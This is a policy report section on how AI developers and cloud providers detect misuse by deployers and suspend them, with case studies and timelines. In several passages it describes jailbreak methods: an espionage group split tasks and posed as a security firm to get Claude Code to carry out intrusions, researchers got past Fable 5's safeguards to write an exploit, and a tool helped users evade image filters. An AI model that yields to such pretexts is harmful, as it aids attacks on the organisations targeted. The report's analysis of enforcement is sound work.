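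Developers routinely cap how much a customer can use, but hourly limits are harder to find as a response to misuse. OpenAI's published list of consequences, for example, doesn't include lowering a suspected customer's cap. This seems a missed opportunity, because a lower cap would slow an attacker who needs thousands of attempts, and most honest businesses could tolerate it for a day while staff investigated.

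The paper also called for an industry-wide approach and for dedicated response teams, modelled on the security centres that many large companies run around the clock. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was creating a team to watch 24 hours a day for reports of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. It was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

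For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, but it doesn't promise when it will finish. A jailbreak scale also doesn't specify when to suspend a customer, so the industry still has no common standard for the decision that matters most to deployers.

### The same-day shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

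Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required it to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

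Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day and left its other models running. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Americans therefore lost access too, although the order didn't apply to them.

A developer can switch off a model within hours, even one available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic didn't have to trace an account, review evidence or decide who was to blame, because the government had already made the decision and one setting applied to everybody. Finding one abusive deployer among thousands is slower because it requires all those steps.

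Better identity checks at sign-up would have helped only partly. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have satisfied the order, which also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could have asked its direct customers for passports, but deployers are usually companies, which often don't know their end users' nationalities themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that developers and their customers now need to consider whether they should have controls for checking users' nationality. Such controls would make a future cut-off more precise, but they would require many people to hand over identity documents to use a chatbot.

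Restoring the models took much longer than switching them off. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. At first Fable 5 returned only on Anthropic's own services. Anthropic promised to re-enable it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible.

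Mythos 5 may have come back sooner because Anthropic already knew its few customers by name, so the government could approve particular organisations, which it couldn't do with the general public. Vetting customers beforehand can therefore let them regain access sooner, as well as make a block more precise.

### OpenAI's long notice to Cursor

OpenAI took a much slower and narrower approach with Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, after SpaceX bought it. SpaceX also owns xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX it intended to end the contract that supplied OpenAI's models to Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, 76 days after that notice.

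OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had broken them. By OpenAI's account, Twitter violated its contract after Musk bought it, and Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI was acting on a prediction and didn't accuse Cursor of misuse, so it had no continuing abuse to stop.

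OpenAI typically negotiates custom contracts with large partners, and its agreement with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. It chose the latest date the contract allowed, so that developers who relied on its models in Cursor would have time to adjust. Cursor could keep the models it had until the shutoff, but OpenAI decided not to give it any future ones, including the forthcoming Astra, which OpenAI considered more sensitive. Sharing future models seems to have been the risk that worried OpenAI most.

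The plan affected only one deployer, Cursor, and its users would still have other ways to reach OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. Cursor had also been offering Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI business, since July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Having a second supplier can keep a deployer in business through a cut-off that would otherwise close it.

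Seventy-six days' notice would be far too long for an abusive deployer. If Cursor had been a deepfake service and OpenAI had received valid evidence on 28 August, California's deadline would have fallen on 27 September, 46 days before the planned shutoff. The long notice was reasonable only because OpenAI wasn't trying to stop misuse that had already begun.

Deployers also have reason to worry about the motive. OpenAI presented the decision as one about trust, but it would also weaken a product that now belonged to a competitor. Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025. After reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's Claude capacity with less than five days' notice. If developers can use the same power against abusers and rivals, a suspended deployer will find it hard to tell whether it was cut off for abuse or for competing.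 Constantin points out that EU rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not customers whose provider drops them.

### Mistaken suspensions and appeals

OpenAI expects its cybersecurity checks to flag some legitimate research and defensive work because it is still adjusting them. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The improved classifier it added before restoring the model blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.

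Wrongly suspending an organisation can do far more harm than wrongly refusing a request, so a developer that lets a classifier refuse requests automatically should be much more reluctant to let it close accounts. A good rule would be to require a person to look at the evidence before any suspension that affects more than one user, unless the danger is immediate.

OpenAI's appeals process starts with a link in the warning email. Customers who can't open that email can use a separate form. OpenAI asks for the organisation's ID, how the customer uses the service, and what the customer has done to fix the problem. It also asks for the dates of any suspected break-in and details of charges the customer doesn't recognise. A deployer whose key has been stolen should therefore save its own usage records and bills before it starts cleaning up.

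OpenAI promises to answer appeals "as promptly as possible" but sets no deadline, which is a serious weakness when the restriction lasts only a week. Suppose a company sells a tool for testing small firms' networks with their permission. It has 300 customers and sends no safety identifiers. On Monday 1 March 2027, one customer's tests look like a real attack, and OpenAI revokes the company's access to its cybersecurity model. The other 299 customers lose the tool as well. If the company appeals on Tuesday and gets an answer a week later, on 9 March, the restriction will have expired the day before. Winning the appeal would clear the company's name, but its customers would already have gone without the tool for the full week.

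Developers have limited financial reasons to answer faster. Their terms often disclaim liability for losses caused by a suspension, as Anthropic's do on Bedrock, so the deployer bears most of the loss from a mistake. California's deepfake law further favors suspension, because it makes acting late risky and sets no penalty for cutting off the wrong customer. The main restraint is commercial, since a developer that readily restricts its models may lose business to one that doesn't. O'Brien and colleagues also worried about this restraint.

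Even a developer can lack a proper appeal. Anthropic disagreed with the June order from the start, and said the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones identified the same flaws and all of them could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but if it is right, its customers lost the model for 19 days because of capabilities that competitors' models also had.

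Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is transparent and based on technical facts. Deployers could reasonably ask Anthropic and OpenAI to make suspension decisions in a similarly transparent and factual way. A suspension notice should give a date by which someone will decide the appeal and, as far as possible without helping an abuser, identify the rule and the traffic concerned. If people depend on the suspended service, the developer could restore its harmless functions first and keep the risky ones blocked until the review ends.

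## When the deployer reaches the model through a cloud provider

A cloud provider can be a host, which rents out the computers that run the deployer's website or app, or a reseller, which offers the developer's model on its own platform. One company can be both for the same deployer, but complaints about the website follow a different procedure from misuse of the model.

An operator who loses only one of these services can often stay in business. They can move the site to another host and keep using the same model, or keep the site's address and customers while they look for a replacement model.

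### Reporting a website to its host

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all accept abuse reports from people who aren't their customers. AWS takes them by web form or email, and processes the forms faster. According to AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs*, a person reporting harmful content must give the exact web addresses and explain why the content breaks AWS's rules. Anyone who thinks the content is illegal should name the law it breaks. A report of a hacking attempt must include the time and time zone, the network addresses on both sides and extracts from the logs.

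AWS then identifies the responsible customer, partly by checking who was using the network address at the time, and sends that customer the complaint. AWS warns that it may block the customer's servers or suspend its account if it doesn't reply within 24 hours. The customer can use its reply to dispute the report, and can get more time in exceptional cases, according to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*. AWS sets no deadline for resolving a report. As the Parler case showed, AWS's contract also lets it suspend a customer in breach without first giving it time to fix the breach.

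Google has a public form for reports from outsiders. The October 2025 version of its cloud terms (Google, 2025) gives customers 24 hours to correct a violation, but another clause allows Google to immediately suspend any customer that breaches certain restrictions, including one against using the service in violation of the usage policy. Google can therefore immediately suspend nearly any customer that would otherwise get 24 hours.

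Microsoft's *Abuse Report* portal sorts reports into categories that include phishing, malware, illegal activity and "Responsible AI", which covers breaches of principles such as safety and privacy. A deepfake site could fit under illegal activity or Responsible AI, so a victim has to guess which to choose. One report can list up to ten web or network addresses, and an API accepts longer lists, according to Microsoft's *What's new in the MSRC Report Abuse Portal and API* (2024). Reports about Responsible AI must go through the portal, however, so a research group with 300 deepfake addresses would have to file 30 reports in that category if it allows ten addresses per report, and more if it allows fewer.

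Microsoft promises customers "reasonable notice" before a suspension unless it believes it must act immediately, but it doesn't specify a number of hours. Two posts on its support forum show how much the notice can vary. In *Azure DDoS*, LilianneChoy-1157 described a complaint about attack traffic from a client's servers, in which Microsoft threatened suspension only if the client failed to respond. Tilada (2025), the student who posted *Account Deactivated Without Clear Reason*, had no chance to respond before being suspended. Microsoft's automated systems detected what looked like a password-guessing attack from the student's virtual machine on 12 May 2025, and Microsoft suspended the subscription immediately. The student was still asking for an explanation on 6 June. According to a reply a week later, someone else may well have hijacked the machine.

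The three hosts also differ in how much they switch off. AWS tries to disable only the resource that holds the prohibited content. This limits the disruption to an honest customer, but if the operator of a fraudulent site also buys access to a model through Bedrock, disabling the site's web server could leave that access intact. Google suspends whole projects, which stops everything running in them, according to its *Project suspension guidelines*. After nine months, Google marks the project for deletion.

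A mistaken suspension can last for weeks. In 2024 Google told customers that it answered most appeals within two business days. By May 2026 a Google community manager had acknowledged waits of up to three weeks and warned that a duplicate appeal could send a customer to the back of the queue (ErikaB, 2026, *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process*).

Notifying the customer makes sense when the customer is careless or compromised, but it gives a malicious customer a day's warning and a copy of the complaint. AWS adds another step for sexual images shared without consent, including AI fakes. The person depicted must first try to contact the website, if she can identify it, and can turn to AWS only if the site doesn't respond or remove the image. She must also sign a statement that she is identifiable in the image and didn't consent to its distribution. AWS may forward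 her report to its customer, though it withholds her contact details unless she agrees in writing.

Often the reporter can't tell who hosts a site. Many sites use Cloudflare, a network that relays traffic between visitors and the site's server and hides the server's address. Cloudflare sends complaints to the site's owner or abuse contact and tells them to respond within 24 hours. If the site has no working contact, Cloudflare forwards the complaint to the hosting provider, according to its *Abuse report obligations*.

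### How quickly harmful sites come down

The best measurements concern phishing, where criminals imitate a bank's website to collect passwords. In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (2007), Moore and Clayton tracked about 1,700 ordinary phishing sites. The median site stayed up for about 20 hours, but the average was 62 hours because a minority survived much longer. One gang that spread its sites across many hijacked computers kept them up for about 95 hours on average.

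Half of the ordinary sites therefore disappeared in less time than AWS and Google now give a customer to respond. Hosts presumably took many of them down without waiting for an answer, since a fake bank page has no innocent explanation. An AI image editor or chatbot usually has an innocent explanation, so a host would probably take longer to decide.

Detailed reports get malicious sites cleaned up much faster. For *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) sent notices about sites that were spreading malicious software. Within a day, 32 percent of the sites covered by a detailed notice were clean, against 13 percent of those with no notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62 and 45 percent. The median clean-up time was therefore between one and 16 days with a detailed notice, and more than 16 days without one. Notices with few details had about the same effect as no notice,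 which is a good reason to supply everything on AWS's long list of required evidence.

How quickly a host acts also depends on who complains. Moore and Clayton found in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (2008) that websites with child sexual abuse images stayed up for about a month on average, far longer than phishing sites, although the images are illegal almost everywhere. Banks pursued the hosts of phishing sites directly, in any country. Hotlines for abuse images passed reports to the police or to another hotline in the host's country, and each transfer took time.

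The pattern probably still holds for AI misuse, although these studies are old and hosts have since automated much of their work. A bank can pay a specialist company to pursue a fake site every day, but a woman who finds a fake nude of herself usually has to pursue the site alone.

### The companies behind "nudify" sites

*AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, from the publication Indicator, examined 85 nudification websites in July 2025. Based on the sites' source code, Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Google's sign-in button was available on 53. Some also took card payments through companies such as PayPal and Coinbase, either directly or through an intermediary.

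A few months after this publicity, five of the ten leading nudifiers still used Cloudflare and six let visitors log in with Google, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. The ten sites drew more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier. This sample differs too much from the earlier one to show how many sites any company dropped in between. A site that uses Cloudflare may keep its files with another host, so these counts don't show who could take a site offline completely.

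The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies online harms, reported in *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) that the sites rely on a highly concentrated set of infrastructure companies, and that a small number of connected operators often run several sites. A host that investigated the operator behind a complaint could therefore remove a whole group of sites. If it disabled only the resource named in the complaint, as AWS prefers to do, the operator could direct visitors to a sister site.

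ISD also found that many sites display the logos of familiar payment companies but route the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Pressure on banks and card networks may therefore achieve less than it appears to, which makes hosts and model suppliers more important. The clearest removals on record followed the San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit and letters to Apple and Google.

### Who monitors a resold model

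A cloud provider that resells a model can look for misuse without waiting for complaints, because the prompts pass through its own systems. The data it keeps depends on both the model and the platform. The table compares AWS's October 2026 rules for Bedrock, Microsoft's for Azure, and Google's November 2026 rules for its AI platform, formerly called Vertex AI.

| Model and platform | What the cloud provider keeps for abuse checks | Who can examine it | What the developer receives |
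|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | AWS's software; AWS staff for flagged traffic | No prompts or answers |
| OpenAI's models on Bedrock, except some open-weight ones | Flagged prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | AWS's software | No prompts or answers |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | A sample of prompts and answers from suspicious use | Microsoft's software, then its staff if necessary | No prompts or answers |
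| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Google's and Anthropic's automated tools; Google staff for flagged prompts | Prompts and answers, which the customer must agree to share |

Large customers can often get exemptions. Eligible ones can ask AWS to store none of their traffic to OpenAI's models. Microsoft can approve a customer for modified monitoring. Microsoft then stores nothing for human review but may still run automated checks. If those checks find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access, or ask the customer to accept human review to make later limits less likely.

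In 2026, AWS dropped its requirement that Fable 5 customers share their data with Anthropic, while Google kept the same requirement. Between August and November, Google also added model developers to its description of who runs automated investigations. Anthropic is therefore less likely to read a criminal's prompts if they use the model through AWS's Bedrock service than through Google, although AWS's staff can still read them.

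AWS had strong commercial reasons to change course. Securosis, a security research firm, argued in June 2026 that companies with strict data rules had chosen Bedrock because model developers would never see their prompts. It also complained that one account-wide setting could turn on the sharing before a company's security team knew about it.

A developer with a contractual right to suspend a Bedrock customer may not be able to do so itself. As of April 2026, model developers couldn't enter the AWS accounts in which their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, so Anthropic would presumably have to ask AWS to block a customer. Anthropic's commercial terms also apply on Google Cloud, but Google describes itself as the one that carries out suspensions.

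None of the three monitoring policies provides for telling the developer who a misbehaving customer is. The developer may know some customers by name for other reasons. For example, Google Cloud customers need the developer's approval for zero data retention on certain models. An ordinary abuser has no reason to apply for such an exception, so the customers the developer knows are less likely to be abusers.

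If Anthropic bans a company's direct account, the company could still sign up for Claude through a cloud provider under its own name, and the provider might not know about the ban unless Anthropic told it. The provider's own monitoring could still catch the company. AWS applies each developer's usage policy on Bedrock alongside its own, but its reviewers have to interpret another company's rules and might judge a borderline case differently than the developer would.

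A cloud provider doesn't always cut off access immediately after confirming abuse. In a 2025 version of its policy, Microsoft promised to notify the customer by email and usually let it explain or fix the problem, except in severe or recurring cases. Some customers buy Azure through a partner company. Microsoft's *Online transaction risk management guide* describes how Microsoft alerts the partner to a high-risk subscription. The partner must then investigate and, if it finds the customer fraudulent, suspend that customer's other subscriptions.

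### One complaint on both routes

Suppose a fraudster builds a copy of a bank's website, with a chatbot that persuades visitors to type in their passwords. The site runs on an AWS server behind Cloudflare, and the fraudster has given Cloudflare no working contact address. The chatbot uses an OpenAI model on Azure, bought through a reseller. The bank's security team finds the site on Monday 1 March 2027 and complains about the page and the chatbot. The 24 hours the fraudster has to reply to AWS come from AWS's rules, and the other times are invented.

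| Date | Getting the website taken down | Getting the model switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The bank reports the site to Cloudflare | The bank sends the chatbot's messages to OpenAI |
| 2 March | **Handover:** Cloudflare forwards the report to AWS | OpenAI searches the logs of its own API |
| 3 March | **Handover:** AWS traces the customer and sends it the complaint | **Handover:** OpenAI finds no match and refers the bank to Microsoft |
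| 4 March | The customer hasn't replied, so AWS disables the server | The bank reports the chatbot to Microsoft |
| 5 March | The fraudster puts a copy of the site on another host | Microsoft looks for requests from the old server's address |
| 8 March | The new site is still up | **Handover:** Microsoft finds the subscription and alerts the reseller |
| 10 March | The new site loses its chatbot | The reseller confirms the fraud and ends access |

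The website came down in three days, but the fraud stopped for only one day, because the chatbot's account still worked and the fraudster needed only a new server. It took nine days to get the model switched off, including three before the bank reached Microsoft, the first company that could find the account.

The bank couldn't tell from the site which company supplied the model, but it could have sent the same evidence to OpenAI and the main cloud providers on the first day. If Microsoft and the reseller had then taken as long as they actually did, access would have ended on 7 March. OpenAI could save the bank this guesswork by forwarding such complaints to Microsoft. The handover to the reseller also added two days, which Microsoft could avoid if its contracts let it suspend the subscription before questioning the reseller.

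If this had been a deepfake site, California's AB 621 would probably have given each supplier its own 30 days, starting when it received valid evidence. Evidence sent to OpenAI wouldn't have started Microsoft's 30 days, so a victim, too, has good reason to write to every company that might be involved.

### The early debate over monitoring AI customers

Well before chatbots became a mass product, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues at Cambridge asked in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020) whether cloud companies should monitor their AI customers for misuse. They were thinking mainly of services such as facial recognition, which anyone could add to an app with a few clicks. Providers then relied on crude limits. Amazon's service, for example, would detect no more than 100 faces in one picture.

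They gave several reasons for providers to do more. A harmful product labelled as running on a provider's AI could damage the provider's reputation. Monitoring could reveal breaches of contract and attempts to copy the model. Providers also profit from selling powerful tools cheaply at scale, and they play a more direct part in what a customer's product does than a company that only rents out servers. Because they bill by the request, they already keep some of the records needed for monitoring.

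However, Javadi and colleagues expected some customers to refuse monitoring because their work was commercially sensitive, and warned that monitoring could increase a provider's legal liability. They also acknowledged that usage patterns can suggest misuse but not prove it. A very high rate of facial-recognition requests might indicate mass surveillance, but a busy airport's check-in system could presumably produce the same pattern.

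Cloud providers have since chosen to monitor how customers use AI. AWS, Google and Microsoft all run automated checks on their AI services and reserve the right to cut customers off. Customers objected, for example to Bedrock's data sharing, and in response the providers granted exemptions but kept the automated checks.

It remains unclear whether reading customers' prompts increases a cloud provider's liability. A provider whose staff have read a customer's prompts would struggle to claim ignorance if a victim accused it of knowingly helping. But AB 621 also covers recklessness, so a provider that deliberately avoids reading them may be no safer.

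Cloud providers and developers also haven't agreed on which of them should do the monitoring. The company that can switch off access should be able to see the traffic, so that it doesn't have to rely on another company's account of what happened. On most of these platforms, the cloud provider is the one that can switch off access. The developer mainly needs to know which customers have lost access and why, so it can look for them elsewhere. For example, Microsoft could tell OpenAI that it had suspended a company for fraud, without sharing any prompts, and OpenAI could then check whether that company was also a direct customer.

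## How fast enforcement has happened

OpenAI cut off the toymaker FoloToy within about a day of a critical report on its talking teddy bear. Few other cases have such clear dates. Companies sometimes disclose how long they took to act after discovering misuse, but rarely how long the misuse had been going on.

### FoloToy's teddy bear

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested the bear, a $99 toy called Kumma, for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, PIRG's annual toy-safety report. They bought four AI toys and got three to work. They asked each toy about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and other sensitive subjects, both at the start of a conversation and later in longer ones, some up to an hour long.

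Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner chose another model on a web page. With GPT-4o, it told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. If they raised a mature topic early in a conversation, it tended to offer a little information and change the subject. In longer conversations, it explained sexual fetishes in detail and brought up new ones itself, including teacher-student role play.

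The bear's much-quoted instructions for lighting a match came from a different model, Mistral Large, made by the French company Mistral. If OpenAI had searched its logs for those instructions, it would presumably have found nothing. Cutting off access to OpenAI's models also couldn't stop the bear from giving the same answer through Mistral's.

Before publishing, PIRG asked OpenAI for its position on other companies using its models in children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require deployers to keep minors safe, and said it monitored its services for violations. It isn't known whether that monitoring ever flagged FoloToy.

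There may have been little for it to find. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to bring up the word "kink", so the testers may have produced much of the bear's explicit traffic themselves. Testers can deliberately provoke a failure that might not appear in ordinary use for months. The time Kumma spent on sale therefore measures how long children were at risk, not how long they were hearing about fetishes.

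PIRG published the report on Thursday 13 November 2025, but accounts of when OpenAI acted differ:

- Landymore, in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*, wrote that OpenAI confirmed the suspension on the Friday.
- Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* reported that OpenAI told it on a Sunday that it was suspending FoloToy.
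- Michigan Public (2025) carried an NPR story on 20 November that put the suspension "earlier this week", which would mean the following week.

According to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025), PIRG published a statement on 14 November quoting OpenAI as having already "suspended this developer for violating our policies". OpenAI therefore suspended the developer no later than 14 November, a day after the report came out. The later dates are probably when OpenAI replied to each news outlet.

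A day is very fast, but it covers only the last part of the exposure. PIRG didn't publish the dates of its tests, and nobody has published when Kumma first gave such answers. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the bear could have been using it for up to 18 months. Tracing the customer was unusually easy because the report named FoloToy, whose product page listed the model.

FoloToy also acted quickly. It first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit of the whole range. It put the toys back on sale before the end of November, after about a week of review. In late December, Combs (2025) reported in *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns* that, according to PIRG, the company had changed the toy after its audit.

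It is unclear which model the bear used after that. According to AFP, FoloToy said on its website that the bear ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But in March 2026, PIRG found FoloToy claiming to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1. OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in the same week as PIRG's report, so FoloToy's claim about the model can't have been an old label it forgot to remove. FoloToy may have been lying, or it may have regained access under another name. Landymore also mentions that it could have used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, but GPT-5.1 isn't one of those, so the claim would still have been false.

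FoloToy could also have bought access through a reseller, possibly Coze, since a platform for building chatbots can offer models from several companies. In that case FoloToy's two claims would be compatible, and OpenAI could truthfully say that it had revoked FoloToy's own access. OpenAI hasn't explained how it checked, so we can reliably date the suspension but not the end of the exposure time.

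### Toys that stayed on sale in 2026

The Alilo bunny, which PIRG first criticised in December 2025, was still failing PIRG's tests almost a year later. PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the bunny and a $120 GoLabs panda gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, as Kumma's had.

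Because OpenAI had denied that Alilo was its customer, campaigners had no obvious developer to ask for a cut-off. They turned to the shops.

On 23 November 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to remove children's AI chatbot toys. Within ten days, Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, including Alilo and GoLabs, according to the advocacy group Fairplay, cited in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). Fairplay said Amazon had missed a few toys. Amazon said that brands must get its approval before selling AI toys and meet additional safety and privacy requirements.

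In a similar British case a few weeks earlier, the campaign group Alliance 4 Children had an adult speak as a young child to a plush bunny sold under the name Luocute, and the toy gave sexualised replies. Amazon began removing it after a newspaper made enquiries, according to Mortimer (2026) in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*. The campaigners had found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing.

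The shops, like the app stores that San Francisco's city attorney wrote to, didn't have to trace anything. But removing a toy from sale doesn't disconnect the ones already sold, whereas cutting off the model would affect every toy that relied on it. Amazon also removed brands indiscriminately, including Curio and Miko, whose toys had much stronger safeguards than Kumma in PIRG's 2025 tests.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic found

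In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into the computers of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, so it had access to Claude directly from Anthropic rather than through a deployer.

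The attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude they worked for a legitimate security company testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only at a few decision points in each attack.

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. Anthropic didn't publish a date for each ban. Some accounts may have lost access on the first day and others only on the tenth, so ten days is best read as the upper limit for the accounts it found.

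Anthropic banned the accounts one by one, which limited the damage from each but showed the attackers that someone had noticed them. Banning the first account immediately might have warned the group to abandon or hide the others. Leaving them all open until the investigation ended would have given the group ten more days to steal data.

Anthropic didn't say when the campaign began. It acknowledged that the false cover story let the attackers go unnoticed long enough to launch their operation, and that their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. That suggests some delay, but it could have been days or months. Some security researchers criticised the report for omitting technical details, such as network addresses, that would have let others check it.

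An earlier Anthropic report, from August 2025, included a rare figure for how long misuse lasted. It described a Chinese hacker or group that had used Claude in a nine-month campaign against important Vietnamese organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts but didn't say how long it took to notice them. If it acted within days of noticing, as it did in September, the misuse went undetected for nearly all of the nine months.

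The same August report described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. Anthropic said it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation, but it gave no starting date, so readers cannot tell how long the victims were exposed.

### Accounts used to copy Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It said they had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

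These figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business could easily reach in a week. A limit on each account would therefore have caught little. Anthropic had to find links between the accounts, and said it used evidence such as network addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies got access through services that resell it. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

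In a case like this, the speed of each ban matters much less than the number of replacement accounts. Suppose a network keeps 20,000 accounts open and the developer closes 1,000 a day, each within an hour of detecting it. If the network opens 1,000 new accounts a day, the copying continues at the same rate, even though the developer could report an average cut-off time of one hour.

The copiers could also adapt faster than any legal deadline would require a developer to act. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic didn't publish when it detected each campaign or how long it took to close the accounts.

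Anthropic has a commercial interest in this story because the three companies are its competitors. The story is still useful evidence about returning customers, because it is unflattering for a developer to admit that thousands of banned accounts were replaced.

### Stolen access to OpenAI's models on Azure

In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using stolen API keys to generate images that broke its rules. The keys belonged to customers who had paid for OpenAI's models on Azure. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the people responsible, whom it couldn't yet name, in a federal court in Virginia.

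According to Microsoft, the defendants had built a service around the stolen keys. It included a program called de3u, which let people create images with OpenAI's DALL-E model without writing code and helped them get around the filters. The group sold access, along with instructions for making harmful images. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged members, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

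Microsoft said it revoked the criminals' access when it discovered them. But press accounts of the complaint say the service ran from July to September 2024, which means it kept running for one to three months after its discovery. Revoking a stolen key is quick, but a group that has stolen keys from several companies can switch to another.

In the lawsuit, the court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, which it couldn't have done with a ban alone. Microsoft announced the seizure in January 2025, and some of those involved then deleted web pages and parts of their infrastructure. The seizure helped keep the group from returning, but it came almost half a year after Microsoft first noticed the thefts.

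The complaint doesn't establish when the misuse began. The earliest dated activity in it is from around the time Microsoft discovered the misuse, so the thefts may have started earlier. The customers whose keys were stolen could have noticed unexpected charges on their bills, but nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that any of them reported the misuse before Microsoft discovered it.

### The cases side by side

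A blank cell in the table means the companies have published no figure. The table omits the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor, because neither was a response to a deployer's misuse.

| Case | Who noticed first | Days from start to detection | Days from detection to cut-off | Did the actor return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoloToy's bear, 2025 | PIRG | | At most 1, counted from PIRG's report | The toy returned to sale; its access to OpenAI's models is disputed |
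| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | | Up to 10 | |
| Attacks on Vietnamese organisations, reported 2025 | Anthropic | About 270, including the time to cut off access | | |
| Copying of Claude, reported 2026 | Anthropic | | | Yes, through new accounts |
| Stolen Azure keys, 2024 | Microsoft | | Roughly 30 to 90 for the whole service | |
| Alilo's bunny, 2025–2026 | PIRG | | About 365 until Amazon removed it; no model cut-off reported | |

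Most of the numbers are in the second column, and they vary for understandable reasons. FoloToy was one named company with a public product. The espionage group had several accounts that Anthropic had to find, and the Azure group had a supply of other people's keys. The time to cut-off seems to depend more on how many accounts a developer has to find than on how fast it can disable one.

The only figure for detection time is about nine months, which includes the time taken to cut off the attacker. One case can't establish a typical delay, but it shows that a developer's own monitoring can miss a capable attacker for much of a year. Anthropic and Microsoft can search at least some old records for an account's first abusive request, so they probably know the detection time in some of the cases where no figure is given.

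A developer that deletes its logs after 30 days may be unable to date misuse that began nine months earlier. It could still publish the date the customer opened the account, which would set an upper limit on how long the misuse lasted.

### What developers publish about enforcement

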